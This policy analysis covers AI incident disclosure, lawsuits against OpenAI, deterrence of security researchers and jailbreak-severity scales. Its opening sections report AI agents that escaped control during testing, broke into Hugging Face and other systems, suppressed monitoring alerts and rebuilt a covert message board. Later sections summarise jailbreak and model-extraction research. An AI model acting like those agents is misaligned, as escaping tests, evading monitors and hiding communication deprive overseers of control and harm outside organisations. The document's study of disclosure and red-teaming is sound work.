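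The California Attorney General's Office sued on November 16 under the same Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a community. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and of misleading the public about its safeguards. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits they produced.

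California's lawsuit also seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total just $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted a violation for each person OpenAI misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order restricting how it tests new models might still be the greater threat.

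The two plaintiffs drew on several kinds of evidence, some of which OpenAI had supplied.

| Allegation | Source of the evidence | Likely to surface without OpenAI's disclosures? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face told OpenAI, which announced the intrusion | Probably, because the victim knew about the attack |
| Agents had already reached the internet in May and taken over an internal tool in June | LASST's account, based largely on the August reports | Not without a whistleblower or an investigation |
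| Agents also entered or probed other organizations' systems | Outside researchers and OpenAI | In part |
| Agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts | OpenAI's own report in October | Not without a whistleblower or an investigation |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI's admission to state investigators | Only through an investigation |

### Whether disclosure caused the lawsuits

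The July announcement came before both lawsuits but probably did not cause them by itself. Hugging Face already knew about the attack and could have made it public. California and LASST are suing over the intrusion and the testing practices behind it, which they could have challenged however the facts emerged.

The August reports probably made the cases easier to bring. Bot Mutiny summarizes LASST's account of the weeks before the attack, in which OpenAI took the compromised internal tool offline on July 5 and resumed testing two days later. The agents quickly rebuilt a covert message board and then attacked Hugging Face. This sequence suggests that OpenAI had a warning before the damage was done. A company lawyer who read the complaint might well recommend a shorter report next time.

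Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also cited two of OpenAI's later publications: the October report on suppressed alerts and a paper published about a month after it, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Findings like these help everyone who works on AI safety, but companies may stop publishing them if plaintiffs regularly use them to show that a company knew about a danger.

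But California also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 incidents. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) gives the number as 28. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. The state also claims that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies being secretive, and its spokesperson pointed to an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including detailed technical reports.

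The spokesperson also complained that California had singled OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The scale of the Hugging Face attack is a likelier reason for the state's choice than disclosure alone, since Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed intrusions by their own models. About 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days.

Staying silent about the Hugging Face attack might not have protected OpenAI for long. In September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May (Uren, 2026, *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*). If a newspaper had revealed the Hugging Face attack in the same way, OpenAI would have had to explain both the intrusion and its decision to hide it.

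### When liability encourages disclosure

Some officials want AI companies to face more lawsuits. On September 15, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that "the best way to guarantee safety" was to make companies liable for what they build, and he opposed the exemptions that AI companies were seeking. A company that must pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and if it must pay extra for hiding the harm, it also has a reason to disclose it.

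Whether the second incentive works depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose an incident would cost a company $10 million in legal bills and lost business if people knew about it. If the company hides the incident and is found out, it pays the same $10 million plus a concealment penalty of *P* million dollars. If the chance of exposure is *q*, hiding the incident costs an average of *q* × (10 + *P*) million dollars. Disclosure costs $10 million, so it is cheaper when *P* is greater than 10 × (1 − *q*) / *q*.

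If the chance of exposure is 90%, a penalty of just over $1.1 million is enough to encourage disclosure. If the chance is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $90 million. The Hugging Face attack was close to the first case, because the victim had already noticed it. An agent that briefly enters a small company's website and leaves no obvious trace is closer to the second, as is a jailbreak that only the vendor's own testers have found. Liability therefore encourages disclosure most for incidents that were likely to come out anyway.

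Investigations can make incidents more likely to come to light. California's inquiry has already led OpenAI to admit more than 80 incidents, though the state says it withheld the details. But a company might conclude that partial disclosure is the worst choice, because the incidents it publishes become evidence and the ones it leaves out become proof of deception. It could avoid this by publishing everything or nothing, and the law needs to make publishing everything less risky.

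Legal experts cited in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect most civil negligence claims to depend on whether a company failed to prevent foreseeable harm. Each public incident makes the next one easier to call foreseeable, including at rival companies, so a company that discloses an escape weakens its own defence if another occurs. Hiding the first escape gives it limited protection, because plaintiffs can usually demand internal records, and a memo about an undisclosed incident would badly damage the company's defence. But potential plaintiffs may never sue if they don't know about the incident.

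Companies also can't yet estimate these costs reliably. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Cautious lawyers may respond by advising clients to say as little as possible. OpenAI, at least, did not immediately stop publishing, since both papers that Bonta cited came out after LASST sued and during California's investigation.

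The case for punishing concealment is strongest when a company fails to tell the victims. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Moussouris argued that AI labs need to be able to notify affected parties when a model escapes, ideally before it harms them. An organization that doesn't know an agent has entered its systems can't change its passwords or fix the weakness. But a victim that is notified also learns that it may have grounds to sue, so the company has a financial reason not to notify it.

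## Evidence on how many researchers are deterred

Account bans and legal threats against researchers sometimes become public, but the research that other people drop after hearing about such cases is much harder to detect. Surveys suggest that a substantial minority of software-security researchers have avoided a project for legal reasons. No published study seems to have measured this among people who test AI systems.

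### Why deterrence is hard to measure

A researcher who decides not to test a chatbot produces no paper or report. If legal worries drive her out of security work, she probably also leaves the mailing lists and forums used to recruit survey participants. Surveys therefore mostly reach people who carried on, which makes deterrence look smaller than it is. But people who have received a threat have more reason to answer a questionnaire about threats, which makes deterrence look larger, and nobody knows which bias is stronger.

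Some researchers worry about a lawsuit but publish anyway, so fear does not always change behaviour. Others drop a project that was dull, slow and legally risky, and could not say which of these reasons was decisive. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges this difficulty. Two researchers who had agreed to help with the study also withdrew because they feared retribution from companies they dealt with regularly, some of which funded their work.

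### What security researchers report

In 2015 and 2016, a working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) surveyed 414 security researchers about what made them hesitate before disclosing a flaw. They could select several answers, and 60% selected the threat of legal action, according to NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*. Yet 92% usually reported flaws to the vendor or through a third party, 4% usually went straight to the public, and only 4% usually kept quiet. Even if everyone who usually kept quiet had selected legal action, more than nine in ten of the researchers who selected it would still have disclosed most of what they found.

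This is fairly good evidence that fear seldom stops people from disclosing altogether. But the question was about usual behaviour, so someone who reported nine flaws and hid the tenth would count as disclosing. It also covered only people who had already found a flaw, so it missed anyone who had been too worried to look. The working group expected its sample to lean towards people with experience of disclosure.

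Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked whether legal concerns keep researchers from studying a product in the first place. They emailed 1,369 people who had posted on vulnerability mailing lists and got 110 usable responses. To avoid leading respondents, they asked about legal concerns alongside four other possible reasons for not studying a product, such as a lack of computing equipment. Just over 38% agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a target, and strong agreement was one and a half times as common for legal concerns as for the other reasons. About 49% had feared legal action at some point, 22% had received a legal threat, and two people had been defendants in court. Some had withheld finished work, including one who reported holding back a vulnerability for a decade.

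The 38% is probably the best available estimate for software, but it is uncertain. Among respondents who had feared legal action, about 53% said the fear had stopped or changed a project, which is only about 26% of the whole sample. Yet a quarter of those who had never feared legal action agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a target, perhaps because they considered this ordinary caution rather than fear. The low response rate is a bigger problem, because if nobody who ignored the survey had ever avoided a target, the share among everyone invited would be about 3%.

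Bug bounty hunters seem less worried. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul and colleagues (2023) asked 56 hunters to list what attracted and discouraged them, had 159 rate the resulting factors, and interviewed 24. Legal threats ranked 15th out of 16 challenges; slow replies from vendors ranked first. But a legal safe harbor ranked fifth out of 15 reasons for choosing a programme, ahead of the programme's reputation. Sixteen of the interviewees said programmes without a safe harbor were risky, and six would not consider joining such a programme.

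These results are consistent with each other if hunters mostly work for programmes that promise not to sue, since they would then have little reason to rank lawsuits among their daily problems. The study acknowledges that it probably missed people who wanted to take part in bounties but couldn't.

A more recent survey, *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), covered 90 security researchers and 22 journalists between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the researchers, 52% had received a legal threat. Doe and Whittaker used social media to advertise the survey as one about threats, and expected people who had been threatened to be keener to respond, so the figure does not show that threats have more than doubled since 2017. Of the researchers and journalists who had received legal threats, 63% did not retract or change their work. Some of those who did retract or change it had an employer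 that wanted to avoid a lawsuit, or had no lawyer to advise them. Fear of threats had affected the work of 44% of all respondents, including some who had never received one, but this figure also covers threats from criminals.

Interviews give a better idea of what deterred researchers do. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the US and UK about 130 projects and incidents, along with eight professionals who support researchers in legal difficulty. Some researchers had abandoned projects, and others had kept the flaws they found to themselves. *Above the Parapets*, a summary by disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, reports that three said they had been offered large sums for these private collections. A deterred researcher can therefore leave users worse off than if she had never looked, because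 a criminal could steal or buy her record of an unfixed flaw.

Park and Thomas chose people who had experienced legal risk, so their interviews can't show how common any of this is.

### Asking for permission first

A worried researcher could ask the vendor for permission. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tried this with 75 companies that made consumer electronics or software. Two academics and two independent researchers each wrote to a share of them, asking to test one product per company. More than half the companies never replied, and only 15 agreed. Two of the 15 set no conditions, and four wanted editorial control over the published results.

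Companies agreed to requests from academics much more often than to requests from independent researchers. Of the companies contacted, 13 of 38 said yes to an academic and 2 of 37 to an independent researcher. Excluding companies that might not have received the request and exchanges that the team itself ended, the figures are 13 of 33 and 2 of 20.

The university letterhead may not explain the whole gap. Only four people sent requests, and one of the independents did not follow up unanswered emails with a letter. The companies the academics approached were also about three times as likely to have a published disclosure policy as those the independents approached. Still, the result is what one would expect, since a university has lawyers and a company looks bad if it threatens a university. For an independent researcher, asking may even backfire, because it tells the company what she plans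 to do even if the company never answers.

### Researchers who stopped studying X

Social media research is the nearest comparison to research on commercial AI, because in both fields the company being studied controls researchers' access. In September 2023, two months after X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 academics and civil-society researchers. Sheila Dang of Reuters reported that the respondents had cancelled 30 projects about X, paused 47 and moved 27 to other platforms.

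Most respondents to this survey blamed the dropped or changed studies on X's decision to end free access to its API, which had given academics about 10 million posts a month. The replacement cost up to $42,000 a month. Separately, 104 of the 167 respondents named legal action as a concern. People sometimes misread the survey as proof that lawsuits stop research. Tech Policy Press' *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action*, for example, claimed that most of the researchers who dropped or changed these studies cited fear of a lawsuit. The two findings may have been confused partly because the cancelled, paused and relocated projects also happen to total 104.

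The survey suggests that losing access and fearing a lawsuit can reinforce each other. Researchers who couldn't afford the API could have scraped posts from the website instead, but Josephine Lukito, who helped run the survey, told CJR's *Q&A* (2023) that X's readiness to sue over scraping had created a chilling effect. An AI researcher whose account is suspended faces a similar choice over whether to open a second one.

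### What carries over to AI testers

The software evidence probably applies most directly to AI in contract law. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), a summary of the interview study, reports that contracts are by far the most frequently cited legal risk, ahead of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Nearly everyone who tests a commercial chatbot has accepted the vendor's terms, whereas someone who takes apart a router she has bought may never have agreed to any terms that forbid it.

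The advantage that academics enjoy probably carries over too. This matters because many people who find jailbreaks are hobbyists with no institution behind them.

Neither the NTIA working group nor Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked about losing an account, which many AI testers are more likely to face than a lawsuit, so their software surveys may understate deterrence in AI. They may also overstate it, because both predate *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's 2022 policy, which reduced the risk of prosecution. None of these surveys covers a vendor's own employees.

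Recent research on AI testers has mostly covered other topics. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) studied how organizations help or hinder people who red-team generative AI, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied how practitioners think about risk and build their test data. Neither measured how often people avoided a test or withheld a result for fear of the vendor. The accounts of a chilling effect in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) come from informal discussions among colleagues, and the 350 or so researchers who signed the related open letter were a self-selected group who agreed with it. This evidence makes it very likely that some AI researchers are deterred, but it can't be used to estimate the proportion.

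### Counting the known cases

Legal actions are easier to count than abandoned projects, but there is no complete register of legal actions against AI testers. The closest equivalent for software research is *Research Threats*, a public list that disclose.io maintains with help from volunteers. Its entries from December 2017 to April 2023 name no AI developer. This is only weak evidence that AI developers rarely take legal action against testers, because a copy of the list from September 2025 had no entry later than April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release.

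In the newest case on the list, four computer-science students sent an ordinary report of software flaws to FreeHour, which makes a timetable app. They gave the company 90 days to fix the flaws and asked whether they might qualify for a bounty. FreeHour took the deadline and the mention of payment as a possible threat and went to the police, who searched three of the students' homes and seized their computers.

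None of the best-known disputes over AI testing is a lawsuit or prosecution against a good-faith outside researcher. The table gives the closest case of each kind.

| Action | Closest well-known case | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | The German programmer fined for using a password he had found in a company's software | Poorly, because the software was not an AI system |
| Lawsuit | OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway over an extracted system prompt | Poorly, because Pathway was a competitor |
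| Legal threat | Eurostar's suggestion that persistent researchers might be committing blackmail | Well, though it was only a remark |
| Account suspension | Midjourney's ban on Reid Southen | Well, though its motive is disputed |

Suspensions are almost certainly the most common of the four. Vendors don't publish how many good-faith testers they suspend, and may not know. Public counts also omit private threats, and the most effective threats are the least likely to become public, because a researcher who has given in to a threat has little reason to publicize it.

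### Two explanations for a low count

The danger may be exaggerated. Vendors benefit from free testing, and suing a well-meaning student would badly damage a company's reputation. People constantly publish jailbreaks, often under their own names, and the 2024 safe-harbor paper cites well over a dozen studies of attacks on AI models. Most of this work would not exist if fear of vendors were overwhelming.

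Lawsuits may also be rare because fear of being sued stops people from testing at all. Suppose 1,000 people would like to test a vendor's model, and the vendor sues one in every 100 who publish. If fear stops 950 of them and the other 50 publish, the vendor would file half a lawsuit on average, so there may well be none. The average would be the same if all 1,000 published and the vendor sued only one in 2,000, so the number of lawsuits can't show how many people were deterred.

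The amount and type of published research is a better guide to how many researchers are deterred. The large number of jailbreak papers shows that fear does not stop most testing. It is weaker evidence about tests that carry more legal risk, such as checking whether one customer can reach another's data, or about people without a university to defend them. Deterrence in AI therefore probably affects which flaws people look for, and who looks, more than the total amount of research. There is some support for this from software, where Gamero-Garrido and colleagues heard from researchers who avoided companies known for making threats.

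### Studies that could settle more

Researchers could estimate a safe harbor's effect by comparing how many valid reports a vendor receives before and after adopting one. They would also need data from a similar vendor without a safe harbor, because reports can rise for other reasons. Suppose the first vendor's valid reports rise from 40 to 70 a quarter, while the second's rise from 50 to 65. The second vendor's 30% increase suggests that the first would have received about 52 reports anyway, so the safe harbor would account for roughly 18 of the 70.

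Such a study should count only confirmed flaws, since AI tools now make it easy to send in worthless reports. It should also record how many people were reporting for the first time, because they are the most likely to have held back before. The main difficulty is that vendors often announce a safe harbor together with a bounty or a new model, either of which could also attract more testers. Comparing vendors that adopted safe harbors at different times would help, as would excluding any that raised bounty payments at the same time.

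An experiment could avoid most of these problems. A vendor could invite 2,000 researchers to test its model and randomly divide them into four groups. The first group would get a promise that the vendor would not sue them, the second a promise that it would not suspend their accounts, the third both promises and the fourth neither. The invitations would otherwise be identical. If the promise about accounts produced many more confirmed flaws than the promise about lawsuits, that would show that the fear of suspension matters more to AI testers than the fear of being sued. To be fair to the fourth group, the vendor could also refrain from suing or suspending them, without telling them so.

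Neither design would reach people who had already given up on the field. Universities could help find them, because projects that were planned but never carried out often leave records such as ethics applications, grant proposals and requests for legal advice. A study could follow, say, 200 planned AI tests from the first application and ask the researchers why any of them never produced a paper, while they still remembered.

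## Weighing the costs of disclosure against its benefits

A researcher may have good reason to stay silent about a flaw even when reporting it would make everyone else better off, because she bears most of the costs of a report while most of the benefit goes to the vendor's customers. Simple arithmetic shows how far her interests can differ from everyone else's and how little it might take to change her mind.

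### The researcher's decision and society's

Compared with staying silent, her expected gain from reporting a flaw privately to the vendor is

*G* = *R* − *p* × *L* − *q* × *A* − *T*

Here *R* is the value of the payment and credit she receives. The probability of a legal dispute is *p*, and *L* is what the dispute would cost her. The probability of losing access to the model is *q*, and *A* is what that access is worth. *T* covers the time she spends on the report and the lead she loses to other teams while she waits to publish.

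Suppose a researcher finds a chatbot that leaks conversations and expects $15,000 in reward and credit for reporting it (all numbers here are invented). She sees a 2% risk of a $200,000 legal dispute, an average cost of $4,000, and a 20% risk of losing access worth $15,000, an average cost of $3,000. She also values the lead she would lose at $10,000. These costs total $17,000, so *G* is −$2,000 and she keeps quiet.

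The equivalent sum for society adds *H*, the harm that a fix prevents, and subtracts *M*, the harm done by attackers who learn of the flaw through the disclosure:

*S* = *G* + *H* − *M*

Suppose a criminal who found the leak would do $500,000 of damage, and her report would cut the chance of that damage from 40% to 5%. *H* is then $175,000. If there is also a 1% chance that her report reaches a criminal before the vendor has a fix, *M* is $5,000. *S* is $168,000, because her silence would save her $2,000 but cost everyone else $170,000.

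A stricter calculation would leave out transfers, such as a bounty the vendor pays or credit she loses to a rival team. In this example, that would lower the total by at most $15,000.

Her decision depends on the risks as she sees them, which may differ from the actual risks. None of the best-known disputes over AI testing is a lawsuit against a good-faith outside researcher, so her 2% estimate of the legal risk may well be too high. If she put it below 1%, she would report the flaw. Better information about how rarely vendors sue could change some decisions without any new legal protection.

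### Which protection would change her mind

Removing either the legal risk or the risk to her access would be enough to make her report the flaw. Halving the lost lead, perhaps through a shorter wait before publication, would also be enough. Partial protection might not be, because the legal risk would have to fall by more than half, or the risk to her access by more than two-thirds.

These figures are right only if she cares about average outcomes alone. Most people would pay more than $4,000 to avoid a 2% risk of losing $200,000, because they could lose their home. Economists often model this by valuing money on a logarithmic scale, on which losing half their wealth hurts a rich person and a poor person equally. If she owns $250,000, losing $200,000 in the dispute would leave her with a fifth of it. On this scale she would pay up to $250,000 × (1 − 0.2^0.02), or about $7,900, to remove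 the legal risk. Risk aversion adds less than $100 to the cost of the smaller risk to her access, so the table doesn't include it.

| Protection | Her gain from reporting, on average | Her gain if she is risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$2,000 | −$5,900 |
| No risk of losing access | +$1,000 | −$2,900 |
| Lost lead halved | +$3,000 | −$900 |
| No legal risk | +$2,000 | +$2,000 |

If the researcher is risk-averse, protection from legal action is the only one of these measures that changes her decision by itself. Larger bounties are a poor substitute, since the vendor would have to pay her almost $6,000 more to offset a risk that costs her $4,000 on average. The vendor might give up very little by promising not to sue if it never intended to sue good-faith researchers.

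For someone whose university pays for lawyers, *L* might be small, and losing access or publishing second would be a bigger worry. A hobbyist with $20,000 in savings can't lose $200,000, but she could go bankrupt, or withdraw her findings as soon as the vendor's lawyers write to her.

### Flaws that vendors fixed after outside reports

In October 2026, researchers at the security firm Parameter found that a malicious link to a shared ChatGPT conversation could let an attacker read the private chats of anyone who opened it. According to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026), they reported the flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty on October 18. OpenAI reproduced the attack, raised its severity to the most serious category and fixed the flaw by October 26. Parameter had tested the attack between separate accounts, not on real users. No criminals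 are known to have used the flaw, so it is unclear how much harm the report prevented.

The flaw was in ChatGPT's website, and OpenAI could fix it for every user at once. Problems in a model itself are usually harder to fix. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered some of the parameters of commercial models through ordinary API access, for under $20 in the case of two OpenAI models. They obtained OpenAI's approval before extracting its parameters and deleted the data afterwards. They also notified every service they knew was vulnerable, and several others that a variant of the attack might affect. By the time the paper came out in March 2024, OpenAI and Google had changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. This attack exposed the vendors' own secrets, which probably made them more eager to cooperate.

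On July 11, 2023, another team discovered that it could get ChatGPT to repeat text from its training data. The researchers told OpenAI on August 30 and gave it 90 days to fix the problem before they published. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that $200 worth of queries yielded more than ten thousand memorized examples. Earlier methods had made ChatGPT look about 50 times more private than any previous model. The paper corrected that impression and warned developers against using such models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards. Developers could act on that warning whether or not OpenAI stopped the attack.

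Claude Fable 5's safeguards also improved after the report that led to its suspension. These cases are good evidence that vendors act on well-documented reports, but much weaker evidence that reporting is safe for the researcher. Most members of the two academic teams worked for Google DeepMind or well-known universities, and one of Carlini's co-authors worked for OpenAI, so *p* and *q* were probably close to zero for them. Successful disclosures are also more likely to become public than reports a vendor ignored. Nobody seems to have estimated how much harm outside reports of AI flaws have prevented, so any figure for *H* is a guess.

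### When disclosure helps attackers

The traditional argument for openness is that hiding a flaw does not remove it. Hall and colleagues trace this idea to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew how it worked. They accept that secrecy can slow attackers as one protection among several, but consider it a poor main defence. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that openness helps only if people examine a system and its developers repair it promptly.

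Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out when publication is likely to help attackers more than defenders. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a published attack but not to invent one. It makes little difference to those who would have found the flaw anyway or who lack the skill to exploit it. Defenders benefit if they learn something new from it and it draws more people into looking for a solution. An effective solution also has to exist and be easy to distribute.

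Software flaws usually score well on these criteria, because vendors can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast them with a weakness in master-key systems that Matt Blaze published in 2003. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and building owners would have had to change their locks by hand. Locksmiths accused Blaze of being irresponsible for publishing the weakness.

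Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with potential for misuse reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits. Nobody can patch people's trust in familiar voices, for example, which criminals exploited by faking a chief executive's voice on the phone.

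This conclusion applies unevenly to flaws in AI systems. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing mainly about research that creates new capabilities, such as text generators, and their paper came out almost three years before ChatGPT. By their criteria, the malicious ChatGPT link was much like an ordinary software flaw, since OpenAI could remove it centrally in eight days. A jailbreak that the vendor can only partly block is more like the master-key problem. Flaws in models that anyone can download may be worse, because the developer can't update copies that people already have.

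They also reject the excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same finding, and say a researcher should ask what decision she would want the whole field to make. This is sensible, but she should still consider that attackers may find the flaw on their own. In early August 2023, within a month of the discovery by Nasr and colleagues, several other people independently found the underlying exploit, though they didn't realize that the text it produced was training data. The technique would therefore not have stayed secret if the paper had been withheld, although the paper did reveal how valuable it was.

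The harm also depends on what the researcher discloses and to whom. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a jailbreak has no full fix and that better defences would prevent $20,000 of harm. If she publishes the working technique, attackers use it to do $150,000 of damage. If she tells only the vendor, the defences improve just as much and the expected harm from a leak is $1,000. *H* − *M* is −$130,000 for full publication and +$19,000 for the private report. A policy that deterred both publication and private reports would prevent the damage but also lose the improvement in defences.

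### How long to give the vendor

After a vulnerability is reported privately, someone must still decide how long to wait before publishing it. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), models a public-interest body such as CERT/CC that sets a protected period before publication, and a vendor that then decides when to release a patch. They found that vendors typically release patches later than would be best for society, because they don't bear all of their customers' losses. A shorter protected period pushes the vendor to work faster.

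Suppose, for illustration, that an unfixed flaw costs users $10,000 a day while it is secret and $100,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a fifth of these losses and saves $5,000 for each day it postpones the repair. While the flaw is secret, a day's delay costs the vendor only $2,000, so it waits. After publication, the same delay would cost it $20,000, so it has a strong reason to finish the repair before the publication deadline.

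If the vendor needs at least 30 days to make the repair, a 30-day deadline limits users' losses to $300,000. A 90-day deadline lets the vendor delay the repair and triples the losses to $900,000. But a 20-day deadline leaves users exposed for ten days after publication and costs them $1.2 million. A researcher who doesn't know how long the repair will take may therefore reasonably prefer to risk setting a deadline that is too long rather than too short.

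Arora and colleagues also found that a longer period before publication does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround, the best period is shorter, though early publication may then hurt those who cannot.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes another model, in which a vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update and users decide whether installing it is worth the trouble. Disclosure can be the best policy only if attackers can search for unknown flaws cheaply. If the search is expensive, an update may reveal a flaw that attackers would never have found and can now use against anyone who hasn't installed the update.

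Users of a commercial chatbot don't need to install anything, so this danger largely disappears once the vendor has a complete fix. When a jailbreak has no complete fix, the effort needed to find it still matters. FAR.AI's tests showed that finding a universal jailbreak takes far less effort for Grok 4.5 than for the best-defended models. Under this theory, secrecy protects Grok's users very little, but there is a better case for withholding the details of a jailbreak that took experts months to find.

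### Flaws without a full fix or with many vendors

Arora and colleagues' argument for a deadline works only if the vendor can produce a patch. If no patch is possible, publishing the technique in the example above would raise users' losses from $10,000 to $100,000 a day indefinitely. The vendor couldn't avoid that damage by working faster, though a deadline can still encourage partial defences.

This may be normal for jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls such vulnerabilities "fundamental to machine learning". No model generalizes perfectly from its training data, so some harmful requests will always get through. Vendors can still make jailbreaks much harder to find. In January 2026, more than 1,700 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak for one of Anthropic's defensive methods. In April, however,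 the UK AI Security Institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

For such flaws it makes sense to separate the warning from the technique. At the deadline, the researcher could publish a general description, which would allow a hospital, say, to stop relying on a safeguard that doesn't work. She could withhold the technique until the vendor's defences have made it useless. This keeps some pressure on the vendor and gives attackers much less help, but other researchers can't easily check a claim without the details.

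When a vulnerability affects several vendors, no single publication date suits them all, because some need longer than others to fix it. In the *Whisper Leak* case, some vendors acted months before others and several never replied. Waiting until everyone is ready would let one negligent company delay the warning indefinitely. A fixed date with a short extension for vendors that are making progress seems fairer, provided the researcher can tell which ones are.

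These cases may become more common. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, expects many more disclosures that involve several parties, because people are now using AI to examine the same basic code. The same tools should also make it easier for attackers to find a flaw independently, which is an argument for shorter embargoes. But vendors that receive far more reports may need longer to deal with each one.

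### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Whether a jailbreak deserves an urgent repair, a long embargo or no action depends on its severity, which vendors and governments have had no common way to describe. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale it is developing with other companies for jailbreaks that help with hacking.

The scale has four axes:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
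- Breadth measures how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is automatically CJS-0. Assessors may raise the level but not lower it, for example if the model produced something exceptionally dangerous, a fix is unlikely soon, or attackers could combine the jailbreak with other known weaknesses.

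Anthropic's worked example involves Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a serious rating because it would have given attackers something new. A jailbreak that gets the same behavior from a current model is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and attackers gain nothing.

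Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is reasonable, but it turns Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, that weaker models could do the same work, into a general rule. A bypass that testers have shown only on an easy task could therefore score zero even if it would also work on a harder one.

A technique also scores lower on the discoverability axis if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential than if it is already public. This is a sensible way to measure immediate danger but a bad way to set payments. If a vendor set bounties by CJS level, a researcher who reported discreetly could earn less than one whose technique had leaked. Vendors could avoid this by leaving discoverability out of their reward calculations.

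### Vendors that grade their own failures

The main objection to the scale is that vendors would be scoring failures of their own safeguards, as with bounties. A low score could spare a vendor bad publicity, an urgent repair or a government order. The ban on lowering a level offers limited protection, because the vendor can give low scores on the individual axes to begin with. People can easily disagree about whether an output would "significantly accelerate" an expert.

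Published criteria are still better than unpublished ones, because a researcher can calculate her own score and show where the vendor's differs. The industry-wide scale from the Frontier Model Forum, which Ferreira reported in November, would also make it easier to compare how vendors grade similar jailbreaks. But the Forum's members all have safeguards that could fail, so they share an interest in lenient scoring.

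CNAS proposes that the government do the assessment instead. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. They would assess each one on four axes, which only partly match Anthropic's.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
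|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the unlocked output is | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How widely the jailbreak works | Breadth of capability gain | Universality |
| How easily others can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much effort an attack takes | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| Whether it survives long conversations and agents' tasks | No separate axis | Depth |

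Government testing would remove the vendor's conflict of interest and show whether other models share the flaw. But CNAS also wants the agencies to authorize public disclosure, which could discourage researchers who already fear that a report will lead to a ban. An agency might also delay publication so that it could use the flaw itself. It might be better if the vendor proposed a score and an independent coordinator reviewed it when the researcher objected. The government could then test the most severe cases itself, since it has a strong reason to be involved in those.

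### Which costs are worth keeping

Some of the burdens researchers face are useful because they discourage people from publishing dangerous techniques. To do this well, a burden has to fall more heavily on reckless publication than on private reporting. Several current burdens fall equally on both, and only researchers who report privately have to wait.

If the researcher with the leaking chatbot published everything at once, she would forfeit the $5,000 bounty, leaving $10,000 of her $15,000 in reward and credit. She would avoid the $10,000 cost of waiting but face the same legal and access risks as before. This option, the most dangerous for users, would gain her an average of $3,000 ($10,000 − $4,000 − $3,000), compared with a $2,000 loss for a private report and nothing for silence.

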